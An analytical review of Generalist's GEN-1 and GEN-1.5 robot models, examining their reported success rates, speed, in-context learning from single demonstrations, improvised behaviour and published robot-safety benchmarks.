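$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. Each step costs one point, so a successful attempt that takes 600 steps scores higher than one that takes 900. The penalty for failing is large enough that the robot gains nothing by rushing and dropping the box.

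Two rounds of practice with this reward increased the number of T-shirts and shorts the robot folded per hour by 50%. On boxes, output fell after the first round and doubled after the second. Each round on boxes used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which a person could step in.

Generalist hasn't published its own reward. It credits GEN-1's speed to learning from experience, a new version of Harmonic Reasoning, and pretraining on recordings of people working quickly. Such recordings are a plausible advantage of data hands over teleoperation. Comparing GEN-1's speed before any reinforcement learning with GEN-0's would be an easy way to check this, but the company hasn't reported that comparison.

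To compare folding times, Generalist measured from when the robot touched the cardboard to fold it until the fold was complete. Generalist left out the time to fetch a flat sheet and put the finished box away, which is sensible because other laboratories' robots may do different things before and after folding.

The comparison with $\pi_0$ is the fairest one with a competitor, since the boxes were identical. Generalist also mentions that the newer $\pi^*_{0.6}$ took about as long, but on a "comparable but distinct" box. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* names $\pi^*_{0.6}$ as the previous best and describes box folding as the one claim where GEN-1 and a competitor did exactly the same task, which is true only of the comparison with $\pi_0$.

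Folding was also a small part of $\pi^*_{0.6}$'s factory task. Its robot separated a flat sheet from a stack, folded it, attached a label and put the box in a free space in a crate. Physical Intelligence charts the robot's output on a scale that stops at 16 successful boxes an hour, or one every 225 seconds. The newsletter mentions a four-hour video of the model folding boxes. If that is the factory run of 59 boxes, the robot made about 15 an hour, which is consistent with the chart.

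A robot that only folded boxes at GEN-1's speed could make almost 300 an hour, but most of the difference from $\pi^*_{0.6}$'s 16 arises because that figure also includes time spent fetching, labelling and stacking. If $\pi^*_{0.6}$ folded in 12 seconds instead of 34 and did everything else at the same pace, it would save 22 seconds out of at least 225 per box, raising its output by around a tenth. GEN-1 may also be faster at the other steps, but Generalist's comparison doesn't cover them.

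Amin and colleagues use successful jobs per hour as their main measure because it combines speed with reliability. Generalist's figures allow a rough estimate of this measure for folding alone. At 81% success and 34 seconds per attempt, GEN-0 would correctly fold about 86 boxes an hour. At 99% and 12.1 seconds, GEN-1 would fold about 295, or 3.4 times as many. For phones, the same calculation gives about 51 an hour for GEN-0 and 230 for GEN-1, or 4.5 times as many.

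These improvements are larger than the 2.8 times that Generalist advertises, but they are based on the assumption that the same policy scored 99% and folded in 12.1 seconds, which Generalist doesn't confirm. A policy can often trade some reliability for speed, so the company may have measured its best success rate and its best time with different settings.

### How many tasks reached 99%

The most serious objection to the April results is that Generalist chose which jobs to show. The company writes in its list of limitations that "not all tasks that we have attempted are able to hit these rates", so it isn't claiming that GEN-1 can learn any job to 99%. But this statement doesn't show how many jobs fell short.

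*This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* also asks how the unsuccessful jobs went wrong. If GEN-1 reached 97% on a long, complicated job, a bit more data or practice might be enough to finish the work. If it reached 40%, one hour of robot data is far too little for jobs like that, and customers would want to know what those jobs have in common.

The company selected jobs on which GEN-1 reached 99%. GEN-1's new methods likely worked especially well on these jobs, so the rise from 64% to 99% probably overstates the usual improvement over GEN-0. This selection should distort the comparison between the two versions of GEN-0 less, because neither version had to reach a particular score for the company to show the job. The comparison may still somewhat overstate the benefit of pretraining, since jobs that benefit a lot from it are also more likely to reach 99% with GEN-1.

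Some evidence suggests that Generalist didn't pick only easy jobs. GEN-0 serviced vacuums successfully only half the time, and without pretraining it almost always failed. The six jobs are also varied and involve materials such as soft cloth, bending cardboard and small car parts. According to the newsletter, this range is the most distinctive thing about GEN-1, and no other model is known to have shown as much control across simple, dexterous tasks.

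The company's own goals also suggest that 99% isn't yet typical. In Generalist's *beyond world models* (2026), Florence describes reaching 99% "broadly" as a future milestone. That would mean achieving it on most of the jobs customers bring, including ones Generalist didn't choose.

News coverage doesn't add independent evidence. The Robot Report repeated the success rates, endurance runs and speeds and attributed them to Generalist. The company's later posts haven't reported success rates for any new tasks. It gave none for the tools it showed in July, and in August it referred back to GEN-1's results of 99% and above.

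The August post reports its newer results more informatively. For GEN-1.5, Generalist gives average success rates over ten short tasks, 59% after a single example and 83% after brief fine-tuning, and shows how much the results varied. Those averages include tasks on which the model did only moderately well, and the April table leaves such tasks out.

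## Adapting with minutes or seconds of data in GEN-1.5

If pretraining supplies most of a robot's skill, a model with more pretraining should need less than GEN-1's hour of robot data. In August 2026, Generalist published experiments in which robots running GEN-1.5 attempted short tasks after five minutes of examples, one minute of examples, or a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds.

The company tested ten tasks, including opening jars, handling zippers and taking money out of a wallet. Each is one short action, whereas packing a phone takes several. GEN-1.5 produces movements at 100 steps a second, so a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds covers 300 to 1,200 steps. The model has 30 seconds of memory, which limits how long a demonstration can be.

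### One demonstration and no training

Fine-tuning stores what a model learns about a task in its weights. *In-context learning* leaves the weights alone and puts an example in the model's input. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, compare the two in a survey of the field. In slightly simplified notation, with $h_t$ for what the robot has sensed and done so far, $A_t$ for its next few movements and $C$ for the demonstration, the two policies are

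$$\text{fine-tuning: } \pi_{\theta_{\text{task}}}(A_t \mid h_t) \qquad\qquad \text{in-context learning: } \pi_{\theta}(A_t \mid h_t, C)$$

In-context learning leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning replaces them with new ones for the task. The robot can therefore switch tasks in seconds, but it loses the skill once the demonstration leaves its memory. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 made in-context learning famous in 2020. Generalist cites GPT-3's average accuracy as roughly 45% with one example in the prompt and up to about 65% with around 100.

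A prompt for GEN-1.5 consists of sensor data and the movements that accompanied it. An engineer drags the prompt into the model's memory on a screen, and the robot's own recent observations fill the remaining space. The memory holds 30 seconds, so a 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for the attempt. The robot starts immediately, with the objects in new positions. It succeeded 59% of the time on average. Generalist describes skills learned this way as more brittle than fine-tuned ones, though the robot can recover from some mistakes.

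Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, studied how a smaller model uses a demonstration. Their model had to copy drawings that were missing from its training data. As it drew, its attention moved through the demonstration at the same pace, staying on the part that best matched the current state of the drawing. When the researchers undid some of the drawing partway through, the attention jumped back to the matching moment and then moved forward again. The copies got worse if the prompt left out the recorded movements or included less than one image per second. GEN-1.5 may work differently, but these results suggest why a demonstration helps more than a picture of the finished result. In simulation, using a demonstration instead of a picture reduced the drawing error by 81%.

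### Ten gradient steps on five minutes of data

Generalist also fine-tuned the model for just ten gradient steps, with five minutes of data for each task, or about 50 demonstrations. Average success rose to 83%. Generalist used settings similar to those in pretraining and didn't tune them for this purpose, so the model may be able to do better with the same data.

At the extreme, the company took a single gradient step on one minute of data and reached 66.5% on a held-out task. This appears to be the result for one task, whereas the 59% from in-context learning is an average over ten, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. On some tasks, a demonstration in the prompt worked better than one to five gradient steps on the same data.

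Generalist gives a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for the 59% and 9 for the 83%. If these describe differences between tasks, about two-thirds of the tasks had success rates between 49% and 69% with a prompt, and between 74% and 92% after fine-tuning. The average over ten tasks is more certain than the result for any one of them:

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 3 \text{ percentage points}$$

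The improvement of 24 points is therefore much too large to be luck. However, Generalist doesn't say what the standard deviation was calculated over or how many attempts the robot made. Even if all ten tasks were equally hard, chance would make their measured success rates differ. With $n$ attempts per task and a true success rate of 59%, the expected standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{n}}$$

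That comes to 11 points for 20 attempts and 16 points for 10. A spread of 10 points would be surprisingly small for ten different tasks unless the robot made a few dozen attempts at each. The 10 points may instead be how much the average varied when the company repeated the whole test.

Ten gradient steps changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist suggests that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has. The size of the change is weak evidence for this, because so few steps can't move the weights far. The 83% success rate after such a small change is stronger evidence, since a network with random weights would learn almost nothing in ten steps.

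The company also plots the weight changes for different tasks and finds that each points in a different direction. This would fit the idea that each task needs its own small adjustment. But two runs on the same task might also change the weights in different directions, because each gradient step uses a random batch of examples. Generalist doesn't describe comparing runs on the same task.

### Teaching a task without robot data

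A person can record a prompt for GEN-1.5 with a pair of handheld grippers, so the task requires no robot data, compared with an hour for GEN-1. Brief fine-tuning can also work without robot data. In one experiment, Generalist taught the model to brush a block into a bowl using five minutes of human demonstrations.

Some prompts came from earlier robot rollouts instead, and Generalist doesn't say how many of the ten tasks used them. The 59% average may include tasks where the prompt contained a few seconds of robot data. Generalist said earlier that the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 trained on no robot data, but it doesn't say the same of GEN-1.5. If GEN-1.5's pretraining did include robot data, the model may already have learned about the arms it was controlling.

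Chi and colleagues also trained policies without robot data in 2024, but each task needed at least 250 human demonstrations. GEN-1.5 can attempt a task after one, so the larger change is that a person has to record far fewer demonstrations.

A prompt can also be a demonstration from a simulator, even though GEN-1.5's pretraining contained no simulated data. A script, a policy trained by reinforcement learning or a person steering a simulated robot can produce the demonstration. Generalist put a simulated demonstration in the model's memory, and the real robot performed the task, even with different hands and with objects in new positions and sizes. Generalist says this works for "a subset of tasks" but gives no success rate.

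In some cases, the robot copied a person who did the task with bare hands in front of its cameras. That would be the easiest way to teach a robot, because the person needs no equipment, but Generalist doesn't say how often it worked.

Engineers can also combine prompts. Generalist placed two separate demonstrations in memory, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both tasks in sequence and added the movements needed between them. The company suggests building longer tasks from a library of short demonstrations.

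Success rates and memory limit this idea for now. If each action succeeds independently 59% of the time, two in a row succeed 35% of the time and four in a row 12%. Two 12-second demonstrations leave only 6 seconds of memory for the robot's own observations. Longer jobs would need shorter prompts, more memory or a way to replace each prompt when the robot finishes with it.

### How much the demonstration contributes

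*Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports two researchers' reactions to GEN-1.5. Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, called learning from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and said GEN-1.5 was the best result so far. He said it brought back the feeling of using GPT-3 for the first time. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, which has invested in Generalist, was cautiously optimistic.

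Fan's main reservation is that success depends on how far the test is from the pretraining data. With enough data, a model may be able to pick up an unfamiliar object without any demonstration, because it has trained on many similar scenes. Generalist says it didn't put the ten tasks into the pretraining data, but they may still have been there, since people often open jars and zippers in the homes where the company records. Generalist compares adaptation to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

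A demonstration may also be unnecessary if the scene makes the task obvious. If the only object on a table is a closed jar, opening it is an obvious thing to try. Patel and colleagues point out that many existing robot benchmarks have this problem. In their survey of in-context learning, Huang and colleagues propose a simple first test, which is to change only the demonstration and check whether the robot's behaviour changes appropriately.

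*In-context Robot Learning Made Simple* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test in simulation. Removing the demonstration video lowered the model's success rate from 66% to 26% on seven tasks that were missing from the training data, but only from 72% to 62% on a test built from an existing set of simulated tasks.

Generalist hasn't published GEN-1.5's success rate with no demonstration or with the wrong one. If the model could do these tasks 50% of the time without a prompt, the demonstration would account for only 9 of the 59 percentage points. In the pencil-pouch recording, an engineer prompted the robot for two different tasks one after the other, which is some evidence that the prompt matters. But the robot could have chosen each task from the state of the pouch, unzipping it when closed and reaching inside when open, so the recording doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

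A customer who wants jars opened has little reason to care whether the skill came from pretraining or the demonstration. The source matters more for unusual jobs, such as assembling a part that exists in only one factory, because the demonstration has to supply more of the information.

### Why the ability might emerge

Generalist didn't train GEN-1.5 to learn from prompts. Its pretraining examples were continuous stretches of recordings, with no jump from a finished demonstration to a new attempt. The company was therefore surprised that prompting worked, and it offers two possible explanations from research on language models.

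One concerns how often activities occur. Physical work may be *bursty*, with an action or object appearing many times within a few minutes and not again for a long while. A few activities may also be very common while a huge number are rare. Bursts make recent events useful for predicting what comes next, and a model can't easily memorize every rare activity in its weights. Together, these conditions would reward a model for using its recent input.

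The other explanation is repetition. Someone who tightens one screw will often tighten another, so a model can predict the second action better by continuing the pattern of the first. A prompt might work because the model treats the demonstration as the first repetition and the robot's attempt as the next. Fan also thinks recordings of people making mistakes and recovering may explain why GEN-1.5 can recover and change its approach.

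Generalist hasn't tested these explanations. It could pretrain two smaller models on equal amounts of data, one on ordinary recordings and one on recordings with the repetitions removed, and compare how well each learns from a prompt.

Patel and colleagues tested the effect of variety and found that, for a fixed number of demonstrations, their drawing model learned better from a few demonstrations of many tasks than from many demonstrations of a few tasks. The model could copy new drawings only when its training tasks were varied enough, and it kept improving up to about 1,000 tasks. A robot trained on just three tasks, all ways of folding a sweater, sometimes made the wrong fold competently. It folded the sweater from the bottom up correctly in 15 of 25 attempts, while a policy given written instructions did so in all 25.

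Generalist's data is extremely varied, so this finding fits GEN-1.5. However, Patel and colleagues directly taught their model to use prompts by training it on pairs of demonstrations of the same task, so their experiment can't explain how the ability appeared without that training. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, is enthusiastic about GEN-1.5 and similar models because they could let people without robotics expertise teach robots. But Paxton writes that the ability doesn't seem to arise naturally in robotics and that developers often have to train for it.

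Research outside robotics gives some support to Generalist's account. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) gave examples to two general-purpose video generators without changing their weights. On many visual and reasoning tasks, the generators made fewer errors when given more examples. Predicting long sequences may therefore be enough to produce in-context learning in several kinds of model, although the generators' developers may have included training that encouraged it.

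In-context learning is possible without pretraining on Generalist's scale. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an open video model on 18,000 simulated demonstrations designed so that the model needed the prompt. Generalist's result is unusual because the ability appeared without such training and covered a range of real tasks.

### Whether more pretraining reduced the data needed

Generalist says that as pretraining continued, its engineers fine-tuned the model on new tasks with hundreds of gradient steps, then tens, then one. It concludes that beyond a certain amount of pretraining, "the cost of adaptation becomes negligible". But the engineers were also deliberately trying fewer steps over time, so this history doesn't show that earlier versions of the model would have failed with one step.

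The company could check this by giving the same ten prompts to copies of the model saved at different points in the eight-month run. It could also fine-tune GEN-1 for ten steps on the same five minutes of data. It has published neither comparison, so some of the improvement could come from changes to the model's design during training, and some of these tasks may have been just as easy for GEN-1.

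Skild AI, a competitor, has published a more direct test. Its *Introducing S1* describes policies trained on between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of data and then given a single demonstration of each unfamiliar task. Success rose with the amount of data and reached 66% at 100,000 hours. Policies trained on the same data but given written instructions reached only 9%. The 66% is an average success rate per step, because people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt every later step. The rate for complete tasks would be lower.

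This is better evidence that pretraining makes a single demonstration more useful, though it comes from a model that Skild trained specifically to follow demonstrations. Skild criticizes competing work, including GEN-1.5, for mostly covering tasks that are short or were already in the pretraining data. Its own examples, which include potting a plant and making pancakes, run for up to ten minutes. Skild has a commercial reason to draw this contrast, but GEN-1.5's tasks are short.

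### GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 compared

| | GEN-1 | GEN-1.5 with a prompt | GEN-1.5 with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the average | Three jobs with many steps | Ten short actions | Ten short actions |
| Data for each task | About 1 hour of robot data, plus any human recordings | 3 to 12 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Gradient steps | Not published | 0 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No |
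| Average success | 99% | 59% | 83% |

The difference in reliability is larger than the success rates suggest. Suppose a box takes six actions, each about as hard as one of GEN-1.5's tasks. At 83% per action, the robot would complete about a third of the boxes:

$$0.83^6 \approx 0.33$$

To complete 99% of them, it could fail at each action only about 0.17% of the time, 100 times less often than GEN-1.5 did after ten gradient steps. The robot's ability to recover from mistakes, which this calculation leaves out, would narrow the gap somewhat.

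It is tempting to plot 59%, 83% and 99% as one curve of success against data, but a simple extrapolation shows why this doesn't work well. Going from one demonstration to about 50 reduced GEN-1.5's failures from 41% to 17%. If failures kept falling at the same rate on a power law, an hour of demonstrations, or 12 times as much data, would give

$$17\% \times 12^{-0.225} \approx 10\%$$

That means about 90% success, even on the short tasks, compared with GEN-1's 99% on longer ones. Two points are too few to establish a power law, and these two come from different methods, one from prompting and the other from fine-tuning. GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning and probably many more gradient steps, which may have contributed more to its last few percentage points of success than the extra data did.

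Skild's results show a similar trade-off between speed and final reliability. The policy with written instructions needed about 380 teleoperated demonstrations to match the policy given one demonstration in its prompt. More data improved it further, to 86% with 2,000 demonstrations.

Generalist hasn't reported how GEN-1.5 performs on GEN-1's tasks. A useful next experiment would be to fine-tune GEN-1.5 on box folding with five minutes, 20 minutes and an hour of data, first without reinforcement learning and then with it. Generalist appears to have released no model newer than GEN-1.5 by early December 2026.

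## Robot behaviour that no one demonstrated

Generalist's engineers have several times seen a robot finish a job in a way nobody had taught it. The hour of recordings used to adapt a robot to a task can't cover everything that might go wrong with a box or a car part, so if the robot copes anyway, it probably learned how during pretraining. A robot that improvises can also make harmful movements.

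### The bag and the washer

The first episode happened in an early test of one of the company's first pretrained models. Engineers had taught a robot to pick up a small bag with its left hand and shake it. In one rollout, it used its right hand instead and completed the task. Andy Zeng, the chief scientist, was sure someone had recorded the task that way. Barry told Automated that Zeng caught flu the following week, spent it watching every minute of the task's recordings, and found that nobody had used the right hand.

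Zeng's search found no example in the task's recordings of the right hand picking up the bag, so that skill almost certainly came from pretraining, where people used both hands for many different activities. This was only one rollout, but it is good evidence for that narrow point. Someone in the pretraining data may even have shaken a bag right-handed, which would make the robot less inventive, but pretraining would still have supplied something the task data lacked.

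A robot running GEN-1 was supposed to put a washer on a shelf with one hand, then pick it up with the other and place it in a slot. While Barry was filming, someone disturbed the robot with a hockey stick. The washer ended up crooked in one hand, and the other hand reached over and turned it in mid-air. Barry says this behaviour isn't in the dataset but adds, "I can't prove it to you". The company now has too many recordings for anyone to watch, so nobody could repeat Zeng's search.

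Generalist is less careful in the GEN-1 announcement. It says the robot also recovered a badly held washer by putting it down to grasp it again, or by wedging it partly into the slot, and it calls such behaviours "well outside the training distribution". They may be outside the recordings of that task, but half a million hours of handwork probably include many people turning a small object with their other hand.

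Generalist's earlier post *Physical Commonsense* makes the more modest claim that GEN-0's robots did "just a little more" than the post-training data would suggest. For example, one nudged a Tic Tac container away from the wall of a bin to make room for its fingers.

Small recoveries like this could explain part of GEN-1's reliability. If a robot misses 10% of its grasps and always gets a second try under the same conditions, it fails only 1% of the time:

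$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

If the model learns from pretraining to try again after a failed grasp, the demonstrators don't have to record every way a grasp can fail. Barry contrasts this with his work at Boston Dynamics on Spot, a four-legged robot that opened doors. Engineers wrote a separate controller for each stage of opening the door, and each controller worked only from a limited range of starting situations. He says the new models work from a far wider range.

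These recoveries may still be rare. If a robot improvises a recovery once in 500 attempts, a run of 1,800 would produce three or four good clips while barely changing the success rate. Engineers are also more likely to remember an odd movement that worked than one that failed. Generalist hasn't published how often either happens.

### A banana, a dustpan and a sheet of paper

GEN-1.5 also did things that were not in its task data, which consisted of five minutes of demonstrations of brushing a block into a bowl. When Generalist gave the robot a banana instead of a brush, it swept the block into the bowl with the banana. It also brushed with either hand and brushed several blocks, although the demonstrations used only one hand and one block.

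With a dustpan, the robot changed its method, lifting the block and tipping it into the bowl. This result is more interesting than the one with the banana because the demonstrations included pushing a long object sideways but not scooping and tipping. Still, people normally use a dustpan to pick things up and tip them into a container, so the robot may have been applying a familiar use of the tool to a new target.

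In another test, Generalist took one gradient step on recordings of a block being placed in an open bowl, then covered the bowl with a sheet of paper. The robot sometimes removed the paper, put the block in and placed the paper back on top. Random movement is unlikely to produce that whole sequence, though it might knock the paper off. Other robots used a free hand to remove a Lego brick stuck to the fingertips, or turned a jar lid with two hands after training on one-handed examples.

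Some models that had learned only to put one block into one bowl began sorting blocks by colour or category. Generalist calls this a "tendency to organize". Unrequested behaviour like this is hard to judge. Sorting might please someone tidying a playroom, but it would be a mistake in a factory that needs one block of each colour in every box.

### Searching 1.9 million scenes

To check whether the brushing task had a precedent, Generalist searched 1,891,392 scenes from pretraining by their descriptions. A search of this kind usually turns each description into a list of numbers, or vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The query becomes a vector too. With $q$ for the query and $d_i$ for the description of scene $i$, a common measure of similarity is

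$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot d_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

The computer returns the scenes with the highest scores. Generalist says that these bore little resemblance to what the robot did with the dustpan, and that "to the best of our knowledge" the pretraining data contains no dustpan used that way. It says something similar about the paper over the bowl.

The search compares words, so it can find only what a person or program wrote down. If the scenes cover 500,000 hours, each lasts about 16 minutes on average, and a description such as "cleaning the kitchen" could easily leave out four seconds of someone scooping up a bottle cap. Even if only one scene in 100,000 contained a close match, there would be about 19 such scenes. The wording of the query also matters, and Generalist hasn't published it. A search for "brushing a block into a bowl" might miss someone pushing crumbs into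 their palm with a piece of card, which is nearly the same movement.

Comparing the movements and images themselves would catch more of these cases. Researchers can also estimate which recordings affected a policy's results. *CUPID* (2025) does this for robot demonstrations with influence functions, which estimate how a result would change if an example had more or less weight in training. Doing this for 1.9 million scenes would take a lot of computation, but it would come closer to showing what the model learned the behaviour from.

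Physical Intelligence did a similar search of the training data for its model π0.7 and found only two episodes relevant to loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The robot failed at the task without guidance and succeeded when a person coached it step by step. This result is more informative than a successful clip alone because it includes the number of precedents and a condition in which the robot failed.

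### Fewer gradient steps, more improvisation

Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 improvises more when it has been trained on a task for fewer gradient steps. The company suggests that a lightly adapted model stays closer to its pretrained weights and so keeps a wider range of behaviour to use when something unexpected happens. Heavy fine-tuning would pull the model towards the few movements in the demonstrations.

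This is plausible, and it fits Sun, Simchowitz and Song's finding that longer pretraining can make a policy lose its occasional successes in hard situations. But Generalist gives no figures, and a lightly trained model also makes more mistakes, which gives it more chances to improvise. The company could distinguish between the two explanations by creating the same problem many times, such as covering the bowl, and counting the recoveries after one, ten and a thousand training steps.

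If Generalist is right, shortening adaptation means that the model learns less from a customer's examples and takes more of its behaviour from recordings that the customer has never seen. After ten gradient steps, the robot may cope better with a covered bowl, but its other behaviour is harder to predict.

### A robot that learned to miss

The robots that missed before every grasp had learned an unwanted habit from their demonstrators. Barry says he can still point out such moments in the company's videos. If people had missed in one recording out of ten, a policy that copied them faithfully would miss about 10% of the time. A robot that misses every time probably learned from recordings in which misses were common, or learned to miss when it detects some detail that usually came before a miss in the recordings.

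Deleting those recordings would also delete examples of people recovering, which may be the source of the useful second try. Adding a missing action is easier, as Barry found when he fixed the hose task.

Automatic filters may not solve the problem. A person can miss an object with a smooth movement, so a filter that scores only the movement could rate the recording highly. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) reports that scores based only on actions fail to find the structural defects that make policies worse. In *CUPID*'s experiments, choosing recordings by some intuitive measures of quality worked worse than choosing them at random.

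Physical Intelligence keeps the flawed recordings and labels them. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on episodes labelled with their speed and a quality score from 1 to 5. People also label the segments that contain a mistake, such as a failed grasp. When the robot runs, engineers ask the model for high speed, high quality and no mistakes. As with the company's Recap method, the model can learn from a mistake without copying it, but a person has to recognise and label the mistake first.

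### What an hour of examples leaves open

In the GEN-1 announcement, Generalist says that emergent behaviour can be a strength but "also at times a liability". It uses *alignment* to mean steering a robot towards the behaviour its user wants, and says that what the robot should not do may matter more than what it must do. One of its examples of improvisation is reaching for a falling object. That is helpful if the object is a washer, but dangerous if it is a knife and someone's hand is nearby.

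An hour of successful box folding says very little about such cases. Behaviour cloning adds up the error over recorded situations, and if no recording has a hand under the flap, nothing in that sum depends on what the robot does when a hand is there. A policy that stops and a policy that keeps folding can have exactly the same training error. Suppose a hazard comes up once in every 1,000 boxes. An hour with 120 demonstrations would include it only about 11% of the time:

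$$1 - 0.999^{120} \approx 0.11$$

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested what policies do in situations like this. It used pairs of simulated scenes that need the same movements, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. Four VLAs were fine-tuned on 100 safe demonstrations for each of ten tasks, close to the number of folds in an hour of robot data. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they completed more of the hazardous ones.

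The pattern held on a real robot arm, where the policy completed 46.0% of its safe tasks and 39.6% of the matched hazardous ones. Its demonstrations had taught it how to hand objects over but not when to withhold them. When the task was to hand something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, it completed 89% of the safe tasks and 82% of the hazardous ones.

In those tests, the instruction also changed between the safe and hazardous versions. A customer's robot is more likely to get its usual instruction on a day when something in the room is different. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases, for example an instruction to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. After π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, was fine-tuned on demonstrations without hazards, the share of simulated attempts that caused harm when only the image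 showed the danger rose from 28.1% to 50.3%. The policies still failed at most tasks, so the rise mainly reflects greater skill. It is still worrying, because the model never declined to act.

*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) reports that ten model families produced movements in response to every harmful instruction it tested. But it counts any movement above a small threshold as unsafe, even if the arm is moving away.

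None of these tests included GEN-1, and its pretraining could make it do better or worse than the models tested. VLAs start with knowledge from images and text, which might help them recognise a cat but evidently doesn't make them stop the arm. GEN-1 learned mostly from people at work, who presumably slowed down around children and pets. It may have learned some of that caution, but Generalist hasn't published a test of it.

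Policies with high success rates can also have less dramatic problems. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether simulated rollouts broke rules against, for example, using excessive force, tilting a held object too far, or moving a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres. Among 15 policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time on tabletop tasks, between 18% and 28% of rollouts broke at least one rule. Some of the rules are strict, and on one kitchen task every successful rollout of every policy broke one, so the task may be partly responsible. Generalist's 99% figures don't show whether GEN-1 dented the phone's packaging or pushed other parts across the table.

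Training a less capable policy isn't a reliable way to make a robot safe. In Chang and colleagues' tests, weak policies did little harm because they rarely finished anything. But *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that weaker models failed more dangerously. The results probably differ because a clumsy arm can hit things without completing the hazardous task.

### Adding examples of what not to do

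Chen and colleagues also added examples of refusal to the training data, in which the robot approaches the work area and then returns to its starting position. On the real arm, hazardous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and success at the safe tasks stayed about the same. They used as many refusals as safe demonstrations, which for GEN-1 could turn one hour of data into two. The refusals also came from the same kinds of paired scenes as the tests, so the results don't show that the robot would refuse a hazard nobody had anticipated. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and hazardous versions looked or sounded very similar.

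Another option is to compare successful attempts. Fan and colleagues collected 1,600 rollouts from π0.5 on one set of tasks and made 607 pairs in which both attempts succeeded but only one was safe. Training the model to prefer the safe attempt raised the share of safe rollouts from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Demonstrations alone can't express this preference. The method also requires the robot to practise, and at GEN-1's box-folding speed 1,600 attempts would take more than five hours of robot time.

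A separate safety check could serve many jobs without new examples for each. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to monitor the scene and keep the robot still if it classified the task as unsafe. On average across hazard categories, the model caught 77% of unsafe scenarios and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. It missed every hazard to property, such as throwing away a wallet. If the model checked each box separately and made false alarms at the same rate, a robot folding 300 boxes an hour would stop unnecessarily about 30 times an hour.

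## What other laboratories' experiments show

All the published tests of GEN-1 come from Generalist, but other laboratories have tested the two ideas behind it: that broad pretraining reduces the data a robot needs for each new task, and that recordings of people can replace recordings made on robots. Their results support the first idea well. Results for the second are more mixed and seem to depend on how closely the person's hand or tool matches the robot's.

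### Toyota's blind test of pretraining

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team, 2025) is the most careful test of the first idea. The team calls a policy trained on many tasks a large behavior model. They pretrained theirs on about 1,695 hours of data: 1,150 from public robot datasets, 468 from the institute's own robots, 45 from simulation and 32 from UMI grippers. Nearly all of it was robot data, so the study tests pretraining in general and is only weak evidence about Generalist's version of it.

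The team fine-tuned the pretrained policy on one task at a time and compared it with an identical network trained only on that task. Both networks included an image encoder pretrained on images. On real tasks, the single-task network got 100,000 gradient steps and the pretrained policy got 30,000 fine-tuning steps. The single-task network is therefore a fairer baseline than GEN-0 without pretraining.

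Before each attempt, an operator arranged the objects to match a picture laid over the live camera image. The operator then ran every policy once from that arrangement, in random order and without knowing which policy was running. Each policy made 50 attempts per task under each set of conditions. The study reports 1,800 attempts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

Five of the real-world tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple or installing a bike rotor, were long and absent from the pretraining data. The single-task policy never succeeded at setting a breakfast table. The pretrained policy completed more of the steps, even with only 15% of the demonstrations. On the new simulated tasks, it matched the single-task policy with less than 30% of the data. The team estimates that, overall, pretraining reduces the data needed by a factor of three to five.

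If pretraining cut the robot data needed by a factor of five, GEN-1's one hour would replace five hours, which is useful but wouldn't transform the economics of robots. Generalist had about 300 times as much pretraining data as Toyota, so its reduction could be far larger. Toyota also measured the reduction on tasks where the robots often failed, and raising the success rate by the last few percentage points to 99% may take much more data, with or without pretraining.

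Even 50 attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. For two policies that each succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} = 0.10$$

A gap in success rates has to reach roughly 20 percentage points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. This may be why pretraining clearly raised the success rate on only two of the five new real tasks, although it clearly raised the number of steps completed on four of them.

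The team also had a second group of people review about 27% of the attempts, and they disagreed with the original verdict on success 2.3% of the time. That disagreement hardly matters for a task that succeeds half the time, but it is more than twice the failure rate that Generalist reports for GEN-1. A 99% success rate therefore depends heavily on how carefully people judged each attempt, although success is probably easier to judge for a folded box than for a sliced apple.

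Pretraining helped more when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policy clearly beat the single-task policy on three under normal conditions and on ten when the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. Generalist hasn't published a comparable test. Its long runs each appear to have taken place in one setting, so they may understate how much pretraining would help in a customer's building.

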